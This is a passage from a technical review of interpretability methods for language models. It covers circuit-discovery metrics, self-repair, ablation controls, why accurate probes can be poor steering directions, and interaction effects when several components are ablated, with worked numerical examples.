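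The objection is sound for small circuits, but the penalty disappears as the circuit grows and the positive components join the negative one. A circuit made of the components measured at 3 and −2.5 is also a poor copy of the model, even if both measurements are right. CMD measures how well the circuit copies the model, so it shouldn't also be used to score the importance estimates. Edin and colleagues have a stake in this, because their own method clearly leads on CPR but only matches the best earlier methods on CMD.

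### Different circuits that work equally well

Mahale's search of GPT-2 small, described earlier, showed that the search settings can change the circuit found. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether such differences mean that the model works in different ways. They used a copying task in which the prompt gives a sequence of random words and then repeats part of it, and the model must supply the next word. They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data, or from a mixture. They ran three searches for each of these five conditions on five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

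They scored each circuit on four measures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | KL divergence between the full model's next-token probabilities and the circuit's; lower is better | 0.21 to 0.71 |
| Sufficiency | Accuracy of the circuit alone | At least 80% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models |
| Necessity | Accuracy without the circuit; lower is better | 0% for 69 circuits and at most 0.44% for the rest |
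| Minimality | Share of the model's edges in the circuit | From 31% on average in the smallest model to 3% in the largest |

Their "faithfulness" runs in the opposite direction to f and covers the whole vocabulary, so readers can't compare it with the scores in MIB.

They also compared each circuit with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all 100. A circuit no better than a random set would have about a 1% chance of doing that. But this test is easy to pass, because random edges usually don't form a path from the input to the output, so almost any working circuit will beat them. Random sets that do form connected paths, or a circuit found for a different task, would be harder controls.

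The circuits had very different edges. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared only 38% of their combined edges, and two from different bands shared 37%. But circuits from one band mostly worked on the others. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added the edges found for only one band to the edges common to all conditions, accuracy on the other bands rose 81% to 97% as much as it did on the original band. In the four larger models, the edges in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

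As the title claims, the many sets of edges reflect one underlying way of doing the task. The model has redundant routes, and small differences in the data determine which ones the search keeps. The null result is more convincing because Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers that used different components for two different rules, and the same procedure detected the difference. The evidence comes from small models, mainly on one artificial task, with a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement. It doesn't rule out differences at particular token positions or inside a component.

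When the ablation used resampling, edges from a band helped that band more than the others, by two or three percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to resampling, because the advantage disappeared under zero ablation and was not statistically significant under mean ablation. This part of the argument is weaker than the rest, because zero ablation left the three largest models close to zero accuracy, so there was little left to measure. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger, at five to seven points, but too variable to be significant, so a small degree of specialisation remains possible.

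The study also shows that accuracy depends heavily on whether whole nodes or only individual edges are kept. Some researchers keep every outgoing connection of any component with at least one edge in the circuit. For the edges common to all conditions, this raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. Most of the apparent success in the largest model therefore came from connections that weren't in the proposed circuit.

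Attribution patching with integrated gradients, one of the best methods in MIB, did badly here. In the four larger models, its circuits had an accuracy of 2% to 15%, compared with 88% to 96% for the other circuits of the same size. The circuits in these models held between 3% and 12% of the edges, and MIB gives little weight to small circuits, which may partly explain why the method did better there. The tasks and scores also differ.

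### How self-repair hides a component's importance

When researchers removed the Name Mover Heads from GPT-2 small, backup heads took over their role, which made the removed heads look unimportant. Researchers call this compensation self-repair and have since found several causes besides backup heads.

One is layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it. Edin and colleagues credit this finding to Rushing and Nanda. A simplified version divides the vector by its length. Suppose one component adds 3 to the first entry, another adds 4 to the second, and the output is the sum of the two entries after rescaling. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so it becomes (0.6, 0.8) and the output is 1.4. Without the first component, the vector is (0, 4), which becomes (0, 1), and the output is 1.0. The first component contributed 0.6 to the original output, but removing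 it lowers the output by only 0.4.

Edin and colleagues found another cause inside attention. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the tokens' values. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. If the experimenter removes the score of either the first or the second token, its weight moves to the other and the output is still 1. Removing both scores moves all the weight to the third token and the output falls to 0, so the joint effect is 1 even though each separate effect is 0.

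Gradients have the same blind spot. If a is a token's attention score, s its weight, and g the rate at which the output z changes with that weight, then for token j

∂z/∂a_j = s_j × Σ s_k (g_j − g_k)

where the sum covers the other tokens. If the tokens that receive nearly all the attention are equally useful, their values of g are equal and the sum is close to zero. Attribution patching then gives a score near zero to components that helped direct attention to exactly the right place.

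Edin and colleagues searched for this pattern in instruction-tuned models with one to nine billion parameters. They found it in every input, between 65 and 1,200 times on average depending on the model and dataset, though the counts also depend on the thresholds they chose. They then ablated the two largest attention scores in these cases, separately and together. Ablating both together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects.

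Their method, GIM, changes how the gradient is computed. It flattens the attention weights so that equally useful tokens no longer cancel out, treats the rescaling in layer normalisation as fixed, and corrects for double counting where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. GIM's average CPR over the benchmark's 11 combinations was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method that ran on all of them. Its CMD was about the same as that of attribution patching with integrated gradients. GIM therefore helps to find components that support the right answer, but there is little sign that it yields circuits that behave more like the full model.

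The effect an evaluator should measure depends on the purpose of the evaluation. If the plan is to remove one head from a working model, the evaluator should measure the effect after self-repair, because the repair will also happen in use. If the aim is to explain what the head normally contributes, that effect understates the contribution. If the plan is to remove several heads, their separate effects may not sum to their combined effect, so predictions about combined removals need their own tests.

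Self-repair also affects the two circuit tests differently. When the circuit is removed, backups outside it can take over, so the model may seem not to need the circuit. Keeping only the circuit removes those backups. If the circuit is enough for the task but the model can do without it, that is a sign of backups outside the circuit. Removing some of the outside heads along with the circuit can show where the backups are.

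### Removing a single direction

An experimenter can also remove one direction from the activations and leave the components in place, as Tigges and colleagues did with sentiment. To tell whether accuracy fell because the edit removed sentiment, the experimenter needs to compare the drop with that from a similar edit unrelated to sentiment.

Removing a random direction is a weak control for removing a learned one. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so a random direction typically holds only 1/768, or 0.13%, of an activation vector's squared length. If the vector has length 10, removing a random direction subtracts a component of length about 0.36, while removing a learned direction might subtract one of length 4. Removing the learned direction could do more damage simply because the change is eleven times as large.

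A fairer control makes the two edits the same size on every prompt. If u is the learned direction and r is a random direction, both of length 1, the experimenter can subtract (u·h)r from the activations h instead of the usual (u·h)u. As for steering, this should be repeated with about 20 random directions. The two edits still differ in kind, because subtracting (u·h)r usually adds an unusual component to the activations, while subtracting (u·h)u removes one. The experimenter can avoid this problem by instead removing the direction of an unrelated concept along which the activations have a component of about the same size. Even if performance drops only when the sentiment direction is removed, a newly fitted probe may still find information about sentiment along other directions.

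## Why an accurate probe can be a poor guide to intervention

Suppose a model records whether a review is positive in two numbers, each higher by 1 on average for positive reviews than for negative ones. Among reviews of the same kind, the numbers are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The best linear probe relies mostly on the second number because it is less noisy. It divides each difference in averages by the variance, which gives the weights (0.25, 4) and an AUROC of about 0.93. Using the mean difference, (1, 1), as the weights gives an AUROC of only about 0.75, because both numbers then count equally.

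Now suppose the later layers use only the first number. A steering step of length 1 along the probe's weights raises that number by 0.06, while a step of the same length along the mean difference raises it by 0.71. Here are those two directions with two others:

| Direction | AUROC | Rise in the first number per step of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe, (0.25, 4) | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| A compromise, (0.16, 0.42) | 0.86 | 0.36 |
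| Mean difference, (1, 1) | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| First number alone, (1, 0) | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The direction that steers best is the worst detector of the four. But if the later layers used only the second number, the probe would be a better steering vector than the mean difference, because a step along the probe would move that number by almost 1.00 and a step along the mean difference would move it by 0.71. The probe's AUROC is 0.93 in both cases because it depends only on the activations and their labels, not on what the later layers do.

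### From the probe to the mean difference

To find out which case is more common in real models, Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole family of directions:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, rescaled to length 1

Here Δμ is the mean difference and Σ is the within-class covariance, a matrix that measures how much activations vary among texts with the same label. I is the identity matrix, so λ adds the same amount to the variance of every number. When λ is zero, the formula gives the best probe in the example. When λ is very large, the differences in variance no longer matter and the formula gives the mean difference. The compromise in the table uses the average variance as λ, (4 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 2.125. Sadeghi and Becker call this average τ and measure λ in multiples of it.

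In the example, the best probe has λ = 0 because the variances are known exactly. Real activations have several thousand dimensions, and Sadeghi and Becker estimated the covariance from fewer texts than dimensions, so some directions appeared to have no variance. A probe that relies on those directions does badly on new texts. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe had λ near τ and an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference.

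Steering worked best much further towards the mean difference, with λ between 10τ and 316τ. The numbers below are steering effects at the same side effect (an equal K on neutral text), as a multiple of the mean difference's effect:

| Concept and model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 | 1 |
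| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 | 1 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 | 1 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 | 1 |

Steering Llama towards truthfulness with the best probe would therefore produce about a fifth of the effect of steering with the mean difference. The loss is much smaller for sentiment, and there is none in Gemma.

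Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, giving 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For each combination, they found the range of directions that detected the concept about as well as the best detector, and the range that steered about as well as the best steering vector. In 59 combinations, the steering range lay further towards the mean difference than the detection range did, and in 55 of these the two ranges did not overlap.

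The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference had practically no effect. At least one of the 59 successes is just as uninformative, because at layer 6 of Gemma every direction had so little effect on truthfulness that the steering range covered almost the whole family. The 60 combinations also share three models and two datasets, so they are far from independent. Even so, a pattern this regular is good evidence that these models resemble the first version of the example more than the second.

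The family comes from a formula rather than from training, so these results are only indirect evidence about trained probes. AxBench's trained linear probe showed the same gap between detection and steering, with an AUROC close to the best and one of the lowest steering scores.

### The best steering direction is less certain

In the sentiment rows, a direction between the probe and the mean difference has a larger effect than either. Sadeghi and Becker chose the best direction on one set of reviews and tested it on another, where its effect was 27% to 56% larger than that of the mean difference. However, the probe used the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words followed by "Overall, the experience was".

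Computing the directions from the steering prompts themselves eliminated the intermediate direction's advantage in Llama and Gemma and reduced it from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The advantage therefore came largely from a mismatch between the steering prompts and the texts originally used to compute the directions. The change also made the best probe a much worse steering vector for sentiment, with λ = τ giving 22% to 54% of the mean difference's effect. The separation between detecting and steering remained in all six combinations.

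How the vector is applied also matters. Sadeghi and Becker found that an intermediate direction had no clear advantage over the mean difference for truthfulness when they added the vector, but beat it by 73% in Llama and 40% in Qwen when they rotated the activations towards the direction, which keeps their length the same. That comparison is hard to interpret because their rotation is stronger on some texts than on others. For intermediate directions in these two models, it was stronger on the task than on the neutral text used to limit the side effect.

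Much of the pattern can be explained by a simple approximation, which assumes that the behaviour responds only to the component of the added vector along the mean difference. When two directions are compared at strengths that give the same side effect, another direction's effect as a fraction of the mean difference's is then its cosine similarity with the mean difference, multiplied by the ratio of its strength to the mean difference's. For example, a direction with a cosine of 0.3 and 1.4 times the strength should have 42% of the mean difference's effect. In the experiment, directions near the probe had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 and allowed strengths 1.3 to 1.5 times as high, so the extra strength could not make up for their low alignment with the mean difference.

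Across the family, the approximation correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00. It underestimated the effect of every direction in Gemma and of the best sentiment directions in Llama and Qwen, so other parts of the push must also affect the behaviour in those cases. The approximation requires only the side effects and one steering measurement, so an experimenter could easily use it to rule out weak directions.

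Probes and steering vectors also transferred differently between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of each pair of models on neutral text and used them to transfer directions between the two. A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probe. A transferred mean difference kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, and it kept less than the probe did in 11 of 12 comparisons. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds they had set in advance. The maps fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, which may account for part of the loss in steering.

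### Three errors in a probe's prediction

A regression probe can be used to predict the size of an intervention's effect, not only to rank examples. If the logit difference is 0.5 higher on average for each extra unit of some feature, the obvious prediction is that adding one unit of the feature will raise the logit difference by 0.5. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) works out exactly how far such a prediction can be from the effect of a small edit.

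Their measure of the effect is the approximation that attribution patching uses, the edit multiplied by the gradient, averaged over prompts. They call it the intervention's attribution. The difference between the probe's prediction and this number has three parts:

predicted change − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

The Stein residual is zero if the output is a linear function of the activations, and appears when the output follows a curve. Suppose a feature x is 0 on half the prompts and 1 on the rest, and the output is 3x² − 2x³, which rises from 0 to 1 but is flat at both ends. A regression through the two groups has a slope of 1, so the probe predicts that a small push will have an effect. The curve's slope is zero at both groups, so the attribution is zero. The residual is the difference between these two slopes, multiplied by the size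 of the edit. In this example, it is an error only for small edits. Pushing the feature from 0 to 1 would raise the output by 1, as the probe predicts.

The omitted-variable term appears when the edit changes something different from what varies naturally. Guo and colleagues give the example of two numbers that are always equal, with an output that depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first number predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1. But adding 1 to the first number alone doesn't change the output, because the model never uses that number. The probe predicts a change of 1, the attribution is 0, and the omitted-variable term accounts for the whole gap.

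The edit–gradient covariance is always zero for steering with a fixed vector, but it can be nonzero when the edit's size varies between prompts, as it does in ablation. Suppose removing a feature lowers its activation by 2 on one prompt and by 0 on another, and the output changes by 1 per unit of activation on the first prompt and not at all on the second. The average edit is −1 and the average sensitivity is 0.5, and multiplying these gives an estimated effect of −0.5. The actual average effect is −1, because the edit is large on the prompt where the output is sensitive to it. The covariance is the difference between the actual and estimated effects, −0.5.

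The example with two equal numbers also shows why more data of the same kind may not help. If the output depended on the first number instead, each prompt would still produce the same activations and output as before, but adding 1 to the first number would now raise the output by 1. No probe, correlation or other statistic computed from those prompts can distinguish the two models. Guo and colleagues prove that the same problem arises whenever the average edit cannot be written as a combination of differences between the observed activations.

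In their experiments, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the activations of comparable prompts differed. They compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, which left at most 11 prompts in a group, and the differences between 11 prompts span at most ten independent directions. Larger groups would cover more directions, but an edit might still move activations in a direction that ordinary text never does.

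An experimenter with access to the model's weights can get the missing information from gradients. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient at every edited position, and the same prompts provide the regression slope and covariances needed for the three terms. Guo and colleagues did this for individual sparse autoencoder features in four models. They first selected features with FDFI, which ranks features by how well their activations predict the output, and used a separate probe for each selected feature.

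| Measure | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, as a share of the probe's slope | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Stein residual, same scale | 61% | 92% | 73% | 58% |
| Omitted-variable term, same scale | 51% | 59% | 46% | 41% |
| Ablations whose direction of effect the gradient predicted | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Ablations whose direction of effect the probe predicted | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |

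The first three rows are medians of absolute values, so they don't have to add up to 100%. The typical probe overstated the effect of a small steering step by a factor of 20 or more, and both kinds of error were large. When Guo and colleagues steered with small steps, the attribution was almost exactly right, with a median ratio of 1.00 between the measured and predicted effects.

The probe looks worse than guessing in the last row, which counts a prediction of zero as wrong. The probes read only the last token of the prompt, so they predict no change for a feature that is active only at earlier tokens. Probes that read an average over tokens mostly avoided this problem but still overstated the effects. The estimates for individual terms are rough because the groups were small. In simulations, the confidence intervals for the Stein residual covered the true value less often than they should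 have.

The attribution is itself an approximation that holds for small edits. When Guo and colleagues steered by as much as a feature's highest observed activation, the attribution still had the right sign for nearly all features. At five times that distance, its estimate was off by more than half the measured effect in most cases. Researchers therefore have to check a large edit by making it and measuring the effect.

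Guo and colleagues also tested whether the gradient would help someone pick a feature to steer with. In 28 combinations of model and task, they steered with each candidate by its highest observed activation and found which had the largest effect. The attribution had ranked that candidate first in 16 combinations, FDFI in three and the probe's slope in one. The attribution is clearly the best guide of the three, although it missed the most effective feature in 12 combinations. They planned this comparison after seeing their main results, and they scored features only by the size of the effect, with no penalty for side effects.

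### Refitting the probe after an ablation

Researchers often test whether a model needs some piece of information by fitting a probe, removing the probe's direction from the activations and measuring how much worse the model performs. This assumes that removing the direction removes the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tested that assumption by training a new probe on the edited activations, and found that the information usually remained.

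Removing a probe's direction can fail to show whether the model needs the information the probe reads. Suppose the activations contain the same answer twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read the answer from the second copy just as accurately. If the later layers use the first copy, the model fails at the task even though the answer is still there. If they use the second, the model performs as before, even though it may depend entirely on the answer.

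Jiang tested this on small networks of five kinds, including transformers, LSTMs (an older recurrent design) and Mamba and Mamba-2 (newer recurrent designs). Each network had four layers and learned to track one of three things: whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, the order of three objects after a series of shuffles, or how deeply the current brackets are nested. Four training runs for each network and task gave 60 cases. In 58 of them, a new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original after one direction was removed.

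Jiang used iterative nullspace projection to remove the information more thoroughly. This method fits a probe, removes its direction, fits a new probe to what remains, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance. Jiang then removed all these directions from the running model and compared the damage to the damage from removing the same number of random directions.

The conclusions changed a great deal. On the odd-or-even and shuffling tasks, removing one direction had reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by less than 5%, which made the information look unimportant. Removing the whole set reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of network and task, while removing random sets reduced it by at most 4%. The table shows some of the individual results, with chance accuracy in brackets.

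| Task and network | Directions removed, of 128 | New probe's accuracy afterwards | Task accuracy lost | Lost with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 (0.50) | 97% | 0% |
| Shuffles, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.18 (0.17) | 98% | 2% |
| Odd or even, Mamba | 72 | 0.51 (0.50) | 46% | 0% |
| Odd or even, LSTM | 100 | 0.86 (0.50) | 97% | 0% |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 0.31 (0.09) | 93% | 59% |

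The two Mamba-2 rows are the clearest evidence that a network needed the information, because the new probe was almost at chance and removing random directions did almost no damage. The LSTM row fails Jiang's test because a new probe could still distinguish odd from even with 86% accuracy. The damage there may therefore come from disturbing the format that the later layers depend on. In 12 of the 15 combinations, at least one run reached the limit of 100 directions before the probe fell to chance.

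In the bracket task, 100 directions make up most of the layer, so removing any 100 is destructive. With 32 directions removed, the transformer lost 83% of its accuracy if they were learned and 4% if they were random. Removing 32 therefore distinguishes learned from random directions much better, although it leaves more of the information readable by a probe than removing 100 does. As with single random directions, the random sets may also remove less of the activations than the learned sets do.

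The third row averages over very different runs. In one of them, removing 23 directions was enough to reduce the probe's accuracy to chance, and it did not hurt the network's performance. We would expect this when information is readable at a layer but the model doesn't need it there, at least in a form that a linear probe can detect. A nonlinear probe might still find the information after the removal.

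Jiang also fine-tuned two small pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on the odd-or-even task. Removing 256 directions reduced Pythia's accuracy by 71% and Mamba's by 89%, compared with about 2% and 1% for random directions. Only four of the 16 runs with pretrained models reached chance, so the information was still partly readable. The results also varied widely between runs.

Removing a probe's direction also did the most damage at a different layer from the one where the probe was most accurate. In Pythia-160M, the probe for bracket depth was most accurate at layer 11, but removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7, where performance fell by 30 percentage points. In Mamba-130M, the probe was most accurate at layer 23, where removing its direction lowered performance by less than one point, compared with 46 points at layer 19. Someone who chose the layer by probe accuracy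 would have concluded that Mamba hardly used the information.

A single-direction ablation can also fail because little of the activations lies along that direction. Researchers often rescale activations before fitting a probe, so that every number has the same variance. Converting the probe's weights back to the original scale gives large weights to numbers that barely vary, and removing such a direction changes very little. Jiang checks for this by comparing how much of the activations lies along the probe's direction with how much lies along random ones. For Mamba-130M on the odd-or-even task, the two amounts were about equal on average, so the near-zero damage from that ablation is not evidence about what the model uses.

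As with removing a head, the measured damage is the right number to use if the plan is to make the same edit in a working model. But presenting it as the damage from removing the concept is misleading.

### When a model does not act on readable information

A probe can also be right when the model's behaviour is wrong. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied this in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and gpt-oss-20b. The models moved through a 5 × 5 grid towards a goal, seeing only the neighbouring cells, or bought products in WebShop, a simulated online shop. For each possible move in the grid, a linear probe estimated the remaining distance to the goal on the part of the map seen so far. In WebShop, a probe predicted which of two products would lead to a better final purchase.

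The probe picked the best action while the model chose a worse one in 34% to 58% of grid states, and in 40% to 44% of WebShop states. The reverse happened in less than 2% of grid states and in 8% to 13% of WebShop states. In WebShop, the Qwen2.5-7B probe was about as accurate when the model chose badly (86%) as when it chose well (83%), so the model's mistakes there didn't come from a lack of information the probe could read.

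This comparison favours the probe, because Luo and colleagues trained it on the correct values, while the models worked from a prompt alone. A probe may also combine facts in ways the model never does. Luo and colleagues partly address this possibility by looking at states where the shortest route requires a detour. Straight-line distance gives the wrong ranking there, but the probe still gave the right one. A linear probe would struggle to plan a detour from a list of blocked cells, so the result suggests that the model had already computed something close to the answer.

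Steering along the probe's direction had only limited and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. Luo and colleagues also tried a second method, which they call Natural Value Transport. It fits a regression that predicts differences in activations from differences in value, whereas the probe predicts values from activations. The resulting vector describes how the activations change when one action becomes better than another, just as a mean difference describes how they change between positive and negative reviews. This vector influenced the choices more consistently, especially in later layers. Sadeghi and Becker found the same pattern in a different kind of task.

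Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, also used a grid and gpt-oss-20b, but edited the model partway through its written reasoning. A nonlinear probe used the activations at up to 12 tokens to predict the model's decisiveness, meaning how much of its probability lay on one move. The rank correlation between predicted and actual decisiveness was 0.77. A baseline that used only the length of the reasoning reached 0.64, so much of the probe's success didn't require the activations.

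Okcu and colleagues then added vectors associated with particular moves at the same tokens. The model switched to the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random vector of the same length. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with activations from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer they tried. Adding one sentence that endorsed the model's second choice had a larger effect. It changed the model's preferred move in every case where the model's probability for the move it finally made was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

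The model's move could clearly be influenced, so the activation edits must have missed whatever determines it. But the probe measured how settled the model's choice was, while the edits tried to change which move it chose. A driver can be equally certain about turning left or right, so knowing how certain the driver is would be little help in changing the direction of the turn. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of a gap between reading and steering than it appears from the numbers. Okcu and colleagues point out that other edits might have worked.

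### Evidence that separation predicts steering

Some evidence supports the other side. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) built mean-difference vectors from 38 multiple-choice datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety, at several layers of six models. For each vector, they measured how quickly the logit difference between the two answers rose with steering strength. They compared this rate with a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the two classes. In the two-number example, the ratio is 2 ÷ (4.25 + 4.25) = 0.24.

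The correlation between the ratio and the steering effect ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across models, and was 0.74 overall after adjusting for differences between datasets or between layers. Part of this correlation may come from how the two quantities are measured. A longer mean difference raises the ratio and, unless the vectors are rescaled, also makes each unit of steering strength change the activations more. However, a second measure that ignores the vector's length correlated nearly as strongly with the steering effect, at 0.63 to 0.82. This measure is the average cosine similarity between the mean difference and the difference within each pair of examples.

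In artificial data with a known concept direction, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the mean difference aligned with that direction. This suggests that when the examples are noisy, the mean difference steers badly because it is a poor estimate of the concept's direction.

These results don't contradict those of Sadeghi and Becker, because the two studies compare different things. Bhattarai and Alhanai always steered with the mean difference and varied the dataset and the layer. Sadeghi and Becker kept the dataset and layer fixed and varied the direction. Invented numbers show how both patterns can hold at once:

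| Concept | Direction | AUROC | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly separated | Best probe | 0.97 | 0.6 |
| Clearly separated | Mean difference | 0.85 | 1.5 |
| Poorly separated | Best probe | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| Poorly separated | Mean difference | 0.65 | 0.5 |

The concept with the higher AUROC is easier to steer with either kind of direction, but the direction with the higher AUROC is worse at steering either concept. A researcher could therefore use AUROC to choose between concepts, but would be misled if they used it to choose a direction for a single concept.

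The correlation may also depend on how researchers measure steering. Bas and Novak scored free text and found practically no relation between separation and steering strength across 50 behaviours, while Bhattarai and Alhanai measured only the logits of answer options. They also note that their evidence is correlational, so something else could make a concept both well separated and easy to steer.

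Comparisons between layers are less reassuring than comparisons between concepts. Here are some of the results from Sadeghi and Becker's layer sweep for truthfulness in Llama, which has 32 layers:

| Layer | AUROC of the best probe | Effect of the mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.46 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.07 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.01 |

The probe is slightly more accurate at layer 20 than at layer 10, but steering at layer 10 has about seven times the effect. By layer 28, the probe can still read truthfulness easily, but it is almost impossible to steer. The limit on the side effect is different for each layer, so the effects are not perfectly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Experimenters can't simply avoid late layers, because steering sentiment in the same model still had a strong effect at layer 28.

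### What probe accuracy can be used for

A probe's accuracy on new data is direct evidence of how well it detects a concept. If the probe is used only to raise an alarm, or to decide when to steer with a different vector, there is no need to test how well the probe's own direction steers the model.

Probes are also useful for checking an ablation. If a new probe trained after the edit recovers the property, the edit did not remove it. If the new probe scores at chance, linear probes can no longer recover the property at that layer, and the experimenter can test whether the model still performs the task.

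Separation can help decide which datasets to try first in a steering experiment. Its correlation with steerability, 0.69 to 0.82, accounts for about half to two thirds of the variation, which is enough to save some effort but too little to predict a single result. An experimenter with many candidate vectors can then use gradients to shortlist those with the largest predicted effects, and test the shortlist by steering at the intended strength.

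A low AUROC is a poor reason to drop a direction from that list. In the two-number example, the direction (1, 0) has an AUROC of only 0.64, yet no other direction has as large an effect on the number that the later layers use.

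## Predicting the effect of removing several components together

Eight heads give 256 possible masks, including the one that removes nothing, and thirteen give 8,192. Measuring all 8,192 on 512 prompts would take over four million model runs, and each extra head doubles that number. To compare many masks, experimenters therefore measure a sample and use an estimator to predict the effects of the rest.

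The simplest prediction is the sum of the separate effects. Suppose removing head 1 lowers the logit difference by 0.2, removing head 2 lowers it by 0.3, and removing both lowers it by 2.0. The predicted drop is 0.5, which is 1.5 too small. This 1.5 is the interaction between the two heads, meaning their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. It can arise when each head compensates for the other's removal, which is a form of self-repair.

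Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, measured interactions between three groups of heads in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task: three Name Movers, eight Backup Name Movers, and two Negative Name Movers, which lower the logits of names that other heads are already copying. The effects below are drops in the logit difference, so a negative number means that removing the heads increased the model's preference for the correct name.

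| Groups removed | First alone | Second alone | Sum | Both together | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name Movers and backups | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 1.87 | 1.06 |
| Name Movers and Negative Name Movers | 0.30 | −2.27 | −1.97 | −0.14 | 1.83 |

The first row comes from one template, and the second is an average over eight kinds of prompt. Removing the Negative Name Movers raises Bob's lead by 2.27 while the Name Movers are promoting "Bob". Once the Name Movers are gone, the Negative Name Movers have much less to suppress, so removing them hardly raises Bob's lead.

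Other researchers have found similar gaps. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports three tests that removed one head and one MLP together. In two of them, the joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by 12% and 33% of their combined size. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found that ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68. Ablating only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it more, so ablating the other 118 as well reversed part of the drop.

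Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove that the effect of removing any set of components is the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction for every pair, triple and larger subset. For thirteen heads, the formula has 8,191 terms, one for each combination of heads that could be removed, so using it exactly takes as many measurements as testing every combination. Using fewer measurements requires assuming that most of the interactions are negligible.

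That assumption is safer with some replacement activations than with others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored each head in two ways, by replacing its output in a normal run and by restoring its normal output in a run on a different prompt. The two scores would be equal if the head's effect did not depend on the rest of the model. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the scores was 0.92 when the other prompt only swapped the two names, but 0.51 when it differed more from the original. An experimenter can run this check on single heads before measuring any combinations.

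### The measurements as equations

Erramilli writes the problem as

y = Ax + w

where y lists the measured effects. Each row of A describes one mask, with a 1 for every head it removes and a 0 for every head it keeps. The unknown map x lists the effect of each head, and the residual w is the part of the measurements that Ax does not reproduce. Here are two possible maps for the example with heads 1 and 2:

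| Mask | Row of A | Measured effect | Prediction with x = (0.2, 0.3) | Residual | Prediction with x = (0.7, 0.8) | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 1, 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Head 2 | 0, 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The first map uses the effects of removing each head separately, so all of its error falls on the joint removal. The second map is the least-squares fit to all three measurements, which spreads the error evenly across them. No choice of two numbers can remove the error entirely. Adding a third column to A, with a 1 only when a mask removes both heads, gives an exact fit with x = (0.2, 0.3, 1.5).

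The residual can also contain sampling error and error from a poor choice of components. Using more prompts reduces only the sampling error. Measuring the same mask again makes one equation more precise but doesn't add a new one.

For edits of adjustable size, such as steering, Erramilli derives a limit on the residual of an additive map. If ε is the size of the edit and y is the effect per unit of ε, then

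|w| ≤ ½LεD² + τ ÷ ε + ν

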